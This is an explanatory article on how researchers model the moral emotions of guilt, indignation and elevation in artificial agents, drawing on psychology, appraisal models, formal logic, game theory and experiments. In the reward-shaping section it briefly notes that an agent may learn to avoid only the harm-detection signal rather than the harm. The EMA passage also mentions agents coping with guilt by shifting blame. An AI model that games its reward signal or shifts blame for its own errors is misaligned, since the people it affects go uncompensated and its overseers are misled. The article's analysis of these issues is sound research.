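# Modelling guilt, indignation and elevation in machine decision-making

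## What guilt, indignation and elevation are, and what it means to model them

Guilt, indignation and elevation are moral emotions, which concern the interests of other people or of society and help to drive moral judgement and conduct. Someone who has wronged a friend feels guilt and tries to make amends. Someone who sees a bully mistreat someone feels indignation and wants the bully held accountable. Someone who sees a stranger do a strikingly good deed feels elevation and may want to do good as well. Researchers in robotics, game theory and machine learning have tried to give artificial agents a working counterpart of these states. Their work belongs to machine ethics, the study of how robots and AI systems can themselves behave ethically.

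Much of the vocabulary comes from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. In *The Moral Emotions*, Haidt (2003) describes a moral emotion as one that arises easily over events in which the person has no stake and that makes the person readier to help others or uphold the social order. Both features come in degrees, so no sharp line divides the moral emotions from the rest. Haidt also offers a test based on *Homo economicus*, a creature that cares only about its own well-being and cooperates only when it expects to gain. Any emotion that people feel but this creature would not is a moral emotion. The creature might refrain from cheating for fear of punishment, but it would feel no guilt over a harm that only it knew about. The test is useful to engineers because a program that maximises its own score closely resembles *Homo economicus*.

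Haidt sorts the main moral emotions into four families:

| Family | Members | Usual occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Other-condemning | contempt, anger, disgust | someone else's bad conduct or character |
| Self-conscious | shame, embarrassment, guilt | one's own failing or misdeed |
| Other-suffering | compassion | another's pain or sorrow |
| Other-praising | gratitude, elevation | someone else's good deed |

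Guilt is a self-conscious emotion, and elevation is an other-praising one. Indignation is a form of anger, which is an other-condemning emotion. Haidt calls his ranking of the emotions speculative, a Western researcher's best guess about his own culture.

Three components of an emotion matter most for modelling it. The trigger is an appraisal, an evaluation of an event that includes who caused it, who suffered and whether anyone broke a norm. The target is the person or act the emotion is directed at. The action tendency is the kind of behaviour the emotion makes more likely, though people often feel the urge without acting on it.

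### Guilt, shame and regret

Suppose a man borrows a friend's bicycle and forgets to lock it, and a thief takes it. His guilt has a trigger (he believes that he caused a loss), a target (the act of leaving the bicycle unlocked) and an action tendency (to confess, apologise and replace it). Guilt also involves judging the act differently than before. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (2023) describes it as aimed at one's own earlier judgement that the act was right. A machine with a counterpart to guilt would therefore need some record of its decisions and a way to re-evaluate them.

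Drawing on a review by Baumeister, Stillwell and Heatherton, Haidt reports that guilt arises overwhelmingly in close relationships, and most strongly when the harm also threatens the bond with the victim. People can also feel guilty about harming a stranger, but less often and less intensely. A designer has to decide whether to copy this partiality. A hospital robot that gave more weight to harming its regular patients than to harming new ones would match human guilt more closely, but it would be worse at its job.

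English speakers often mix up guilt and shame. *When style meets strategy* distinguishes them by what a person condemns, which is a specific act in guilt ("I did something bad") and the whole self in shame ("I am a bad person"). Guilt goes with repair, and shame with hiding and withdrawal. *Integrating Guilt and Shame into the Self-Concept* cites an experiment by Conway and Peetz in which people who recalled a past wrong in specific terms went on to make moral amends, while people who recalled one in abstract terms tended to act in keeping with that wrong. More recent theorists see more overlap between the two emotions and think their effects depend on context. The distinction still matters in practice, because an agent that only lowers a global rating of itself has learned nothing about what to repair.

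Regret is even closer to guilt, since both compare what happened with what a different choice would have brought. They differ in who is harmed. *An Experimental Decision-Making Paradigm to Distinguish Guilt and Regret* (Wagner, Handke and colleagues, 2012) describes an earlier study in which people imagined leaving their clothes and shoes on the bathroom floor. In one version they tripped over the pile and broke a foot, and in the other their mother did. They expected to feel far more guilt when their mother was hurt, but no more regret.

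Wagner and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in real choices. Over 128 trials, 22 participants watched lotteries pay out, with the money going either to themselves or to a fund for a four-year-old girl who needed expensive medical treatment. In half the trials the participant picked one of two lotteries, and in the rest the computer picked. After seeing what both lotteries would have paid, participants rated their emotions. Guilt, unlike regret, was specific to outcomes that affected the girl. The sample is small, but the result agrees with those from the imagined cases. It suggests that an agent that penalises itself for every bad outcome has something like regret. To have anything like guilt, the agent would also need to represent whose loss it was.

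### Indignation, personal anger and disgust

A customer watches a cashier shortchange a tourist who does not know the coins. The customer has lost nothing, but she is angry and wants the cashier to repay the tourist and perhaps be embarrassed. The trigger of her indignation is a wrong done to somebody, the target is the wrongdoer, and the action tendency is to confront, punish or demand redress.

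Anger also has a simpler form, which rats, dogs and toddlers show when something blocks their way to a goal. Human anger usually adds the judgement that the other party had no right to act as they did. Haidt quotes a twenty-year-old woman from an 1898 questionnaire survey who listed slights among the chief causes of her anger, "especially to my parents or friends even more than myself". Indignation and personal anger share that judgement, but they differ in who suffered, and hence in what the angry person stands to gain by retaliating. A victim who retaliates may recover a loss or deter another, while a bystander mostly loses by it.

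Haidt and his colleague John Sabini showed people Hollywood clips of injustice and asked them to rate alternative endings. Viewers disliked endings in which the victim forgave the offender and grew through the loss. They wanted the offender to suffer in a way that matched the offence, to know why, and if possible to be publicly humiliated. Because viewers only rated endings, the experiment shows what they wanted to happen but not whether they would act to bring it about. It also gives designers a reason for caution, since human indignation evidently includes a desire to see offenders humiliated, which few people would want in a machine.

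Disgust also involves condemning others, but it motivates different behaviour from anger. Haidt reports a study in which American and Japanese participants paired anger with violations of rights and fairness, contempt with disrespect and neglected duties, and disgust with violations of physical purity. Disgust makes people want to avoid or expel the offender, while contempt makes them cold and mocking. Haidt argues that only anger motivates direct action to repair the moral order and make offenders mend their ways. Another problem with modelling sanctions on disgust is that people feel it toward others for what they are as well as for what they do. Haidt names it as a major factor in the condemnation of homosexuals.

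### Elevation, gratitude and awe

An act of charity, loyalty, courage or self-sacrifice triggers elevation. *Elevation and the positive psychology of morality* (Haidt, 2003) gives an example from interviews, in which someone on a train is moved by seeing a Japanese gang member give up his seat to an elderly passenger. The paper takes the word "elevation" from a 1771 letter in which Thomas Jefferson recommended novels because their virtuous characters make readers want to do the same. The emotion's target is the person who performed the act, and its action tendency is broad. People report wanting to help others and to become better themselves, often with a warm or open feeling in the chest.

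Haidt and a student found similar descriptions in interviews with 15 people in Japan and eight in a village in eastern India. The samples were small and the researchers already had the emotion in mind, so the interviews suggest but don't prove that elevation also occurs outside the United States. English has no common word for elevation, which makes it awkward to study by asking people what they feel.

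In *Witnessing excellence in action*, Algoe and Haidt avoided the difficulty by describing situations instead of naming emotions. For elevation, they asked students to recall seeing someone do good for somebody else, and for gratitude, a time when they had benefited from another's kindness. Gratitude follows a benefit to oneself and favours the benefactor, whereas elevation needs no personal benefit and can extend to people who had no part in the original deed. They reserve the word "admiration" for the response to skill or talent.

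Awe has a wider range of causes than elevation. Mountains, great works of art and exceptional people can all produce it, and it tends to make people stop and absorb what they are seeing or hearing. Haidt suggested that elevation might simply be awe at moral perfection, but left the question open. *Observing prosociality and talent* reviews later studies reporting that elevation differs psychologically, physically or behaviourally from awe, gratitude, happiness or amusement.

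### Why a designer might choose these three

An agent that lives among others will sometimes do wrong, see others do wrong, and see others behave better than it does. Guilt can lead it to correct its own conduct, indignation can lead it to punish the wrongdoing of others, and elevation can lead it to learn from good examples. The three also make up for one another's weaknesses. Agents without guilt can easily exploit those that have it unless somebody punishes exploitation, and an agent that punishes others but lacks guilt has no reason to examine its own conduct. Guilt and indignation both enforce a standard that the agent already holds, while elevation could raise that standard.

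The list still omits important emotions, such as compassion and gratitude. After an earthquake there may be no wrongdoer to punish, no misdeed to repair and no hero to copy yet, so an agent with only these three emotions would have no emotional reason to rescue anyone. Compassion would give it one. Compassion may also contribute to guilt, since Haidt cites evidence that people who readily feel others' pain are more prone to guilt. Without gratitude, an agent lacks the usual motive for repaying those who helped it.

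Leaving out shame has drawbacks, even though a machine that hides after an error is little use to anyone. A display of shame shows others that the offender recognises the offence, and it makes further punishment less likely. Haidt thinks that shame and embarrassment probably matter more than guilt in daily life. In many non-Western societies, a blend of shame and embarrassment is the central emotion of moral regulation, and anthropologists have questioned whether some cultures have a developed idea of guilt. A machine that regulates itself by guilt alone is therefore based on a rather Western idea of conscience.

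### Recognising, displaying and acting on an emotion

"Modelling an emotion" can mean recognising it in people, as when a program infers from a caller's voice that she is angry. It can mean displaying it, as when a robot lowers its head and apologises. It can also mean giving an agent a functional emotion, which is an internal state that affects the agent's behaviour as the emotion would, whether or not the agent feels anything.

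Recognising an emotion, expressing it and having a counterpart of it that affects decisions are separate abilities. A call-centre program can detect anger without any counterpart of anger affecting its decisions. A robot can apologise for a mistake and then repeat it. A trading program with no face or voice might compensate a client it has harmed and then trade more cautiously. Of the three, only the trading program would have anything like guilt in its decision-making. The test is to remove the internal state that acts as the emotion's counterpart and see whether the agent's choices change.

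*Moral Emotions for Robots*, by Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, gives examples of both display and function. For display, Arkin cites experiments in which people noticed moral emotions in robot-like avatars and interacted better with them. For function, his own group built a guilt component into control software for military robots. The component changes a robot's later behaviour after the robot has done more damage than expected. An engineer can build and test such a component without settling the dispute over whether a state that nobody feels should be called "guilt".

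### Do moral machines need emotions?

Arkin counts moral emotions among the components of moral behaviour in a machine and criticises machine ethics for largely ignoring them. In support he quotes Colin Allen, Wendell Wallach and Iva Smit, who in 2006 contrasted the Stoic view that emotions are irrelevant and dangerous to ethical decisions with newer work on emotional intelligence, which suggests "that emotional input is essential to rational behavior". *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator* (2023) goes further, taking as its standard the fair-minded observer whom Smith imagined as a judge of conduct. It argues that such an observer must avoid the trap of any particular set of rules and must understand emotions, because true sympathy is impossible without them.

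Haidt also summarises the economist Robert Frank's evolutionary argument that emotions are commitment devices, which hold people to strategies that benefit them in the long run, such as keeping a promise, when breaking it would benefit them now.

In their contribution to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson reject the conclusion. They argue that people carried away by their feelings often behave unethically, so a robot does better to follow an ethical principle than to be "subject to the whims of emotion". They still want robots to recognise human feelings and respond properly, but they think it wrong to fool young, elderly or disabled people into believing that a robot has feelings for them.

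Another contributor, Alejandro Rosas, points out that nobody has to program a machine to override moral norms out of self-interest. He does not apply this to emotions, but if the main function of guilt is to restrain selfishness, an agent without selfishness hardly needs it.

The Andersons' worry about deception applies to displays of emotion, not to a functional emotion with no outward expression. Their worry about whims is weaker when the emotion is a number that engineers can inspect, cap or switch off. But once guilt is a fixed procedure ("after causing harm, repair it and be more careful"), it looks much like one more explicit rule, and the emotional design must be justified by what it adds: a response that grows with the harm, persists for a while and can be traded off against other aims. Rosas's point holds for a machine whose every rule a programmer wrote, but less well for one that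 learns by maximising a score, because such a machine can develop selfish behaviour that nobody programmed.

### Payoffs, utility and reward

A few ideas from game theory and machine learning make these arguments precise. A payoff is what a player receives from an outcome, such as money or points. In the prisoner's dilemma two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. With typical numbers (the row player's payoff first) the game looks like this:

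| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting brings the agent 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Two players who care only about their own payoffs therefore both defect and end with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome once everything it cares about has gone in. Wagner and colleagues note that economists sometimes add guilt and regret to utility formulas in order to predict people's choices better. In its simplest form:

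utility = payoff − (guilt weight × guilt)

The guilt weight sets how much guilt counts against other gains. Suppose guilt is 1 when the agent defects on a cooperating partner and 0 otherwise, and the weight is 2.5. Exploiting a cooperator is then worth 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, less than the 3 from cooperating, so the agent will cooperate if it expects cooperation but still defect if it expects defection. If the agent felt guilt after every defection, even against a partner who also defected, it would always cooperate, and a partner without guilt could gain 5 in every round by defecting.

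Indignation and elevation fit the same scheme. Suppose a bystander can give up 1 to take 3 away from an exploiter. If the bystander does this, exploitation yields only 2 and is no longer worthwhile. A bystander who cares only about payoffs will never do it, but an indignant one will if leaving a wrong unpunished lowers its utility by more than 1. Elevation might make an agent give more weight to its partner's payoff after seeing a generous act. In this game, an agent cooperates whatever it expects its partner to do if that weight is above two-thirds.

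A reinforcement learning agent learns from rewards instead of using such a formula. It tries actions, receives a number (the reward) after each, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. A designer can imitate guilt through reward shaping, which means adding a term to the reward, such as a deduction of 2.5 each time the agent exploits a cooperator. The agent then learns to avoid whatever triggers the deduction, which may be the harm itself or only the signal the program uses to detect harm.

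## Deciding when an agent registers each emotion, and how strongly

An agent can respond to a wrong only if it has identified one in its appraisal of events. According to appraisal theories in psychology, two neighbours who find the same broken fence will react differently if one blames a storm and the other blames a driver. Appraisal suits programmers because it splits an emotion's trigger into separate judgements, which a program can make in sequence and store.

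Suppose agent A holds 10 units. It can keep them all or give up 4, which become 8 for agent B. A has told B to expect 8, and agent C is watching. If A keeps everything, it ends with 10 and B with nothing. If A gives up 4, it ends with 6 and B with 8.

| Step | A keeps everything | A gives up 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the event | B receives nothing | B receives 8 |
| Identify the cause | A's choice | A's choice |
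| Compare with a norm or expectation | A told B to expect 8 | A does what it said, at a cost of 4 |
| Estimate harm or benefit | B is 8 short | B gains 8 |
| Assign responsibility | A knew, and could have given | A knew, and could have kept |
| Output an emotion | guilt in A, indignation in C | elevation in C |

When A keeps everything, A and C can agree on every fact and still register different emotions, because A is responsible and C is not. B would register personal anger, since B bears the loss.

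The harm to B depends on A's promise. B starts and ends with nothing, so it is no worse off than before, but it has 8 less than A told it to expect. A program that measured harm by changes in B's holdings would register no guilt.

Elevation needs a further comparison, because keeping one's word is usually the least that others expect. C should register elevation only if A does better than C expects of an ordinary agent. A's gift meets this condition if C expects most agents in A's position to keep the units whatever they said beforehand. If C expects everyone to keep promises, it has reason to approve of A but not to register elevation.

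A simple rule for the strength of guilt multiplies two numbers between 0 and 1:

guilt = responsibility × harm

Harm is B's shortfall as a share of what it expected, here 8/8 = 1. A's guilt is the harm multiplied by its share of responsibility, so it is 1 if A is fully responsible and 0.5 if A is half responsible. C can calculate its indignation in the same way from its own estimates. For elevation, C could multiply the benefit to B by how unusual the act is. If the benefit is 1 and C expects one agent in four to give, its elevation is 1 × 0.75 = 0.75. These rules are illustrative, not measured laws of human emotion.

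The emotion also needs a rate of decay. If A's guilt loses a fifth of its strength each round, it goes from 1 to 0.8, then 0.64, then 0.51. If it decays much faster, it may vanish before A can next pay B. *Sentipolis* (2026), which describes simulated societies of agents, uses the term "emotional amnesia" for agents whose emotional state does not persist. Such an agent may be no more irritable in the turns after an insult, and may form no bond through repeated friendly exchanges. *Emotion-controlled communication in agent networks* avoids this by modelling emotions with analog circuits, in which they build up, drain away and influence one another. But time alone is a poor guide to when guilt should end. If A pays B the missing 8 in the next round, its guilt should drop at once, and if A never pays, there seems to be little reason for its guilt to fade.

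### Two general schemes: OCC and EMA

The best-known general scheme for appraisal is OCC, named after Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins, who set it out in *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions* (1988). They sorted emotions by whether a person is reacting to the consequences of an event, the action of an agent or the qualities of an object. People are pleased or displeased by consequences, approve or disapprove of actions, and are attracted to or repelled by objects.

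Some emotions combine two of these reactions. Disapproval of one's own act is self-reproach, the category that includes guilt. It becomes remorse when the result also displeases one. Disapproval of someone else's act is reproach, which becomes anger when the act also has bad consequences for oneself. Approval of someone else's act is admiration, which becomes gratitude when one also benefits.

C's two emotions fit this scheme only roughly. C has lost nothing, so its indignation is closer to a combination of reproach and feeling sorry for B than to OCC anger. Its elevation falls under OCC admiration, but Algoe and Haidt treat admiration and elevation as separate emotions. A designer who borrows OCC's labels therefore has to check what each one covers.

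*Improving Humanness of Virtual Agents and Users' Cooperation through Emotions* (2019) applies OCC to a virtual character called Aria, who plays a prisoner's dilemma against a human. After each round, the program appraises the consequences and the actions separately, for Aria and for the player. A payoff of 2 or more gives Aria joy and a lower one gives her distress, but her pride depends on whether she gave. The program does not model intensity, so it cannot distinguish a grave wrong from a slight one.

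Guilt depends on keeping those two appraisals separate. When A keeps everything, it has reason to be pleased with its 10 units and to disapprove of how it got them. A program that added both appraisals into a single score could easily register only contentment and lose the disapproval.

EMA (EMotion and Adaptation), a model that Jonathan Gratch and Stacy Marsella described in 2004, derives an agent's emotions from its representation of its plans, past events and expectations. EMA appraises an outcome by how desirable and likely it is and by who deserves the credit or blame. A bad outcome leads to guilt if the agent blames itself and to anger if it blames another. The appraisal changes when the agent's beliefs change, even if nothing new has happened in the world.

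EMA also models coping, which is what an agent does about an unpleasant emotion. The agent can act on the world, for instance by repairing the damage, or revise its interpretation of what happened, for instance by shifting the blame. Both reduce guilt, but only repair helps the victim. A simulation of people needs both because people do both, but an engineer who wants a trustworthy machine would have good reason to leave out blame-shifting.

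*Agents with a Moral Dimension* (Battaglino, 2013) lists EMA's emotions as joy, distress, guilt, anger, hope and fear. None of these corresponds to elevation, so an agent built on EMA would need an extra rule to treat A's gift as more than good news.

### Writing guilt as a formula

Logicians have tried to state exactly when an agent counts as guilty. In *A Formal Theory of Moral Agents*, Lorini (2017) says that a moral agent must be able to recognise the norms of its society, follow them without outside enforcement, attribute responsibility to itself and others, and have moral emotions. On this view, guilt and reproach follow from attributing responsibility. In *A logical analysis of responsibility attribution*, Lorini, Longin and Mayor (2014) treat pride, moral approval and moral disapproval the same way.

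Guiraud, Longin and colleagues, in *The face of emotions*, combine belief, goal, ideal and responsibility in one logic, which they use to analyse what speakers express when they voice an emotion. A simplified formula for guilt needs three of those four parts:

Guilt_A(φ) = Believes_A(Responsible_A(φ)) and Ideal_A(not φ)

In the formula, φ (phi) stands for any state of affairs, such as "B ends with nothing". A has guilt about φ when A believes that it is responsible for φ, and φ goes against A's ideals. Replacing A with C everywhere except in "Responsible_A" gives the formula for C's reproach of A, which applies when C believes that A is responsible for φ, and φ goes against C's ideals.

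The formula still needs a test of responsibility. *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (2018) describes one that Lorini and Schwarzentruber expressed in STIT ("seeing to it that") logic, a logic of action. An outcome depends on a group's actions if it happened and everyone outside the group, even together, could not have forced it. In the illustration, B ended with nothing, and B and C could not have forced that because A could always have given, so A counts as responsible. Lorini and Schwarzentruber could also express regret, rejoicing, disappointment and elation by adding knowledge to the test.

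An engineer can check every part of such a formula. If A registers no guilt, either A does not believe it was responsible or A has no ideal against the outcome, and those faults need different repairs. But the formula is either true or false, so A's guilt is the same whether B is short by 8 units or 8,000. A working agent would also need something like the multiplication rule.

Battaglino starts from values instead of responsibility. Her agent has a ranked set of moral values, each with conditions that put it at stake. An action is morally bad if it puts a value at stake and morally right if it restores one. Suppose A values honesty, which is at stake whenever a promise is broken. Keeping the 10 units is then a bad act and leads to self-reproach, while paying B later is a right act and leads to pride.

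This gives guilt a natural end point, because the value stays at stake until somebody restores it. Oddly, it also means that if honesty was never at stake, simply keeping a promise brings no pride because it restores nothing, whereas breaking the promise and then mending it does bring pride. If an agent chose its plans by the pride they would bring, its self-reproach would need to be strong enough to make breaking and mending promises unattractive.

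Battaglino presents her approach as filling a gap in earlier systems such as FLAME, which learned from users' feedback how to evaluate actions and could not independently work out their moral consequences. In 2013 her own model was still largely a design. She had not yet evaluated it in a real implementation, and she listed mood and decay among her next steps.

### An agent that appraises every round

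A more recent design puts appraisal inside a learning agent. Dmitry Pavlyuchenkov of the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology and Dmitry Gubanov of the Trapeznikov Institute of Control Sciences built it for repeated games. Their paper is in the proceedings of EUMAS 2026, a European conference on multi-agent systems held in Malmö in September. The Russian popular-science outlet Naked Science describes the work in *Выиграть — не значит быть довольным* ("Winning doesn't mean being satisfied").

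After each round, a component called the adapter rates the result in four ways:

| Appraisal | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Material benefit | where the agent's payoff falls within the range it could have received |
| Fairness | how close the two players' payoffs are, after scaling |
| Relationship | how well or badly the partner treated the agent in that move |
| Safety | how much the agent lost compared with its best reply to the partner's move |

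The relationship rating corresponds roughly to trust, and the safety rating to vulnerability. The emotional response then depends mainly on how the ratings have changed since the previous level. This idea comes from prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The model uses the changes to compute how pleasant the event was, how strong the reaction is and which of the four ratings has the agent's attention. These results alter the agent's mood and fatigue. Its overall internal state is its satisfaction with the four ratings plus its mood, minus its fatigue.

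Two neural networks then choose the action, following Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking. The fast, emotional network proposes an impulsive move. If the emotion exceeds a threshold, which fatigue lowers, the agent makes that move. Otherwise, the slow network can accept the proposal, cancel it or turn the agent's attention to another value. The slow network learns to improve the agent's whole internal state as well as its payoff.

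Pavlyuchenkov and Gubanov tested rational, emotional, hybrid and fixed-strategy agents in three games, with 20 runs of 200 rounds for each pairing. In one mode appraisals affected the agents' internal states, while in a control mode the program only recorded the appraisals. In the comparison of agent types, the share of rounds with a negative internal state was 47.1% in the control mode and 21.3% when appraisals affected internal states. The pair's average payoff was 75.5% of a benchmark in the control mode and 79.0% in the other mode.

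The payoff figures are more informative than the internal ones. The appraisals feed directly into the internal state in one mode but not in the other, and the slow network is trained to raise that state, so an improvement in it is weak evidence that the agent behaves better. The two researchers have not yet tested the adapter, mood and fatigue separately or compared the model's appraisals with people's.

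Results also varied between games. In the battle of the sexes, two players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one. Hybrid agents agreed in about 28% of rounds, while two agents that copied each other's last move agreed in all of them. Against a partner that always defected in the prisoner's dilemma, the hybrid agent's cooperation rate fell from 18.2% in the first third of the game to 3.0% in the last. The purely emotional agent's rate rose from 37.9% to 42.4%, so its emotions did not protect it from exploitation.

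The four ratings also don't capture guilt. When an agent defects on a cooperating partner, it receives the highest possible payoff, its partner has treated it well, and it has made its best reply. Only the fairness rating is poor, and it is equally poor for the partner, because the gap between two payoffs is the same from either side. So fairness alone can't distinguish an agent that has done wrong from one that has been wronged. To have a counterpart of guilt, the agent would need a fifth rating for how well it had treated its partner.

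### What makes an appraisal go wrong

Intentions are hard to observe. Suppose C sees that B received nothing but cannot see what A has left. A may have kept the units, or the network may have lost them. C estimates that 30 in 100 agents would keep everything, and it has the network's loss rate, which is one transfer in ten. In 100 interactions, B would get nothing 30 times because A kept the units and 7 times because the network lost a tenth of the 70 transfers sent, so the chance that A is to blame is 30/37, or 81%. If the network lost half of all transfers, the chance would be 46%.

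C could scale its indignation by that probability, but then it would always be wrong about the individual case, too harsh on an unlucky A and too mild on a selfish one. Checking A's balance would be better, since an A that kept everything has 10 units and an A that tried to give has 6. But the balance would not show whether A kept the units because it was greedy or, for example, because it forgot its promise.

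People disagree about whether guilt fits accidents at all. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (2019) excuses an agent that lacks the knowledge to meet an obligation. Doctors ought to stop a patient's bleeding, for example, but a doctor who does not know how is not at fault. An agent built on this principle would register no guilt when the network loses its transfer. *Guilt without Perceived Wrongdoing* argues, against the usual philosophical account, that people can feel guilty merely for having caused something bad, without thinking they are morally responsible for it. On this view, guilt involves a sense that part of oneself has been implicated in what happened.

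A designer can respect both views by storing causal and moral responsibility as separate numbers. If a transfer is lost, a little guilt based on causation alone might usefully lead A to send B another 4 units. Counting the accident as a full wrong would lead A, and any agent that relies on its reports, to judge A too harshly.

Some formal tests fail when agents share responsibility. Suppose three agents jointly hold the 10 units, decide by majority, and all vote to keep them. By Lorini and Schwarzentruber's test, no single agent is responsible, because the other two could have forced the result without it. Each pair is responsible, because the remaining agent could not have forced anything. If guilt applies only to individuals, no agent registers any, even though B gets nothing. One solution is to extend the analysis to collective responsibility and collective guilt, as Lorini, Longin and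 Mayor do, but a program must still decide which member should make amends.

Dividing guilt equally would give each of the three agents a third. But the same rule would give each member of a hundred-agent group only a hundredth, so a large enough group could do serious harm without any member registering much guilt. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) objects more generally that STIT logic will have trouble with some of the standard puzzle cases about causation because it lacks counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if things had been different.

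Agents can disagree about norms even when the facts are clear. A might regard what it told B as a forecast, while C regards it as a promise. C then registers indignation and A registers no guilt, though neither has made a factual error. The result of the formula for guilt depends on whose ideals are used. Under Lorini's distinction between recognising a norm and internalising it, A could record that others see a broken promise without adopting their standard, which would at least let A predict C's reaction.

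A single agent's norms can also conflict. If A has promised its 4 spare units to both B and D, giving them to one breaks its promise to the other. An earlier version of Battaglino's architecture, designed for characters in interactive stories, detected such dilemmas by comparing plans. If each plan restored a value that the other put at stake, the agent treated the plans as incompatible and registered strong emotions. This comparison takes a lot of computation, and a later version built the conflicts into the plans beforehand, so the agent no longer detected dilemmas as such.

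An agent may fail to detect some harm. Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016), in *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, propose robots that learn right and wrong partly from other people's reactions. In their basic example, a robot sees one agent hit another, who cries out or grimaces. The robot should use the victim's pain and the attacker's identity to arrive at an emotion such as anger or compassion, and then intervene. But it would have nothing to react to if the victim suffered in silence or far away. Similarly, B might have borrowed against the 8 units it expected and now owe a penalty that A doesn't know about. A program should record such harm as unknown rather than zero, because it would compute no guilt from a harm of zero.

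Balkenius and colleagues also treat shame as an expectation of social punishment, such as contempt or ridicule, and pride as an expectation of social reward. If A had only this kind of shame, it could disappear once C stopped watching, though B would be just as badly off. Guilt that depends on responsibility and harm does not depend on how many others are watching.

An error about responsibility can do more than make an emotion too weak or too strong. Suppose A tries to send B the units but carelessly enters the wrong address, and the transfer is lost. The correct appraisal puts A's responsibility at 1, so its guilt is 1 and it has a reason to compensate B. Now suppose A's records wrongly indicate that B supplied the address. A might put its own responsibility at 0.1 and B's at 0.9:

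| | Correct estimate | Wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A's responsibility | 1 | 0.1 |
| B's responsibility | 0 | 0.9 |
| A's guilt | 1 | 0.1 |
| A's anger at B | 0 | 0.9 |
| Likely behaviour | compensate B | reproach or penalise B |

One wrong entry has turned guilt into anger at the victim. If C trusts A's records, it will also direct its indignation at B. How easily the agents recover depends on what they have stored. An agent like EMA's, which derives its emotions from its current beliefs, would replace the anger with guilt as soon as someone corrected the entry. An agent that stored only "anger at B, 0.9" and a rate of decay would stay angry for several rounds after learning that B had done nothing wrong.

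## What guilt does to people's behaviour

An agent's guilt helps its victim only if it changes how the agent behaves. Psychologists have tested whether guilt changes people's behaviour, often by making some people feel guilty and observing how they then treat others. People also act on guilt they only expect to feel, but guilt over something already done is simpler to study.

The best-known experiment is by Timothy Ketelaar and Wing Tung Au (2003). As *Exploring the impact of positive and negative emotions on cooperative behaviour* describes it, participants first played 40 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, which showed how inclined each was to cooperate. One group then wrote about an event in their lives that they associated with guilt, while the others described a normal day as neutrally as possible. Everyone then played another 40 rounds.

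Among people who had mostly defected, those who wrote about guilt cooperated more in the second 40 rounds than those who wrote about a normal day. People who had cooperated from the start showed no comparable increase, perhaps because they had little to make up for. Ketelaar and Au suggest that people treat the bad feeling as information about their selfish strategy and change the strategy.

This finding is uncertain, because *Exploring the impact of positive and negative emotions on cooperative behaviour* also tested induced guilt in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and found no significant effect on cooperation. Writing tasks also have a weakness, because participants who have just spent several minutes describing a misdeed may guess that the experimenter expects kinder behaviour and cooperate for that reason.

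It is also odd that guilt about an unrelated event affects how people play a game. *Guilty Feelings, Targeted Actions* (Cryder, Springer and Morewedge, 2012) contrasts an older view, that guilt prompts all kinds of good deeds, with a newer one, that it prompts people to correct a specific offence. Its five experiments support the newer view. Guilty participants were more generous only towards the person they had wronged, and only when that person could notice the gesture. These results are compatible with those of the earlier experiment if its defectors came to see their partner as someone they had wronged.

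If Cryder and colleagues are right, guilt makes people more generous only to the person they harmed, and only when that person can notice. A program that becomes more generous to everybody after causing harm is therefore a poor model of guilt. Designers would probably not want a machine to make amends only when the victim can notice, since many victims would then get nothing.

### People prone to guilt and people prone to shame

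The psychologist June Tangney and her colleagues studied lasting differences between people rather than passing moods. Researchers in this tradition describe everyday misdeeds and ask respondents how likely they would be to react in various ways. Respondents who mostly condemn the act count as guilt-prone, and those who mostly condemn themselves count as shame-prone.

*Human neurocomputational mechanisms of guilt-driven and shame-driven altruistic behavior* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) summarises the findings of this research. Shame is commonly associated with more anxiety, depression, stress, eating disorders and aggression, while guilt is typically unrelated to these problems or associated with fewer of them. Shame is also associated with blaming other people, the response that makes an offender most dangerous to a victim.

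Some of the contrast may come from the questionnaires. The one that Zhu and colleagues used has two guilt scales. On the first, respondents rate, for example, how likely they would be to feel terrible about lies they had told. The second covers how likely they would be to try to make amends, such as by acting more considerately towards their friends. People who score high on the second scale have already said that they make amends, so it is unsurprising if they do so in a laboratory. The first scale is a better test because it covers only how people judge their conduct.

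Zhu and colleagues compared both guilt scales with how much money 42 students later gave to someone they believed they had hurt. Giving had a correlation of 0.39 with judging one's conduct harshly and 0.33 with intending to repair the harm. Its correlations with the two shame scales were 0.20 and 0.16, and neither was statistically significant. But with so few students, the gap between 0.33 and 0.20 could easily be chance.

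*Moral emotions and partnership* (2013) also points to the first kind of guilt. Its participants were in a partnership with moral hazard, where one partner could profit from behaviour that the other could not control. People who were prone to judge their own transgressions harshly behaved more prosocially. This guilt-proneness had an effect in addition to the effects of promises and of what people thought their partner expected of them.

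### How harm and responsibility lead to compensation

Questionnaires and writing tasks don't show which part of a misdeed makes people feel guilty. To find out, Zhu and colleagues designed a game that varied how much harm someone did and their share of the responsibility.

Each participant met three other players in the laboratory, who secretly worked for the experimenters, and felt sample electric shocks at four strengths. All four players then acted as "deciders". In each round they saw a picture of dots for a second and a half and judged whether it contained more or fewer than 20. If any decider was wrong, a fifth player, the receiver, was supposed to get a shock, but the receiver did not exist.

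The strength of the shock, from 1 to 4, set the level of harm. The number of deciders who had made a mistake set the level of responsibility, from 4 if the participant alone was wrong to 1 if all three others were wrong too. After seeing the outcome, the participant received 10 tokens, worth 5 Chinese yuan in total, and could give any number of them to the receiver. Participants lay in a brain scanner throughout and afterwards rated their guilt and shame for the different outcomes.

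Harm and responsibility each increased both emotions, but not equally. The numbers are regression coefficients, so a larger one means a stronger effect:

| | Effect on guilt | Effect on shame |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to the receiver | 0.74 | 0.23 |
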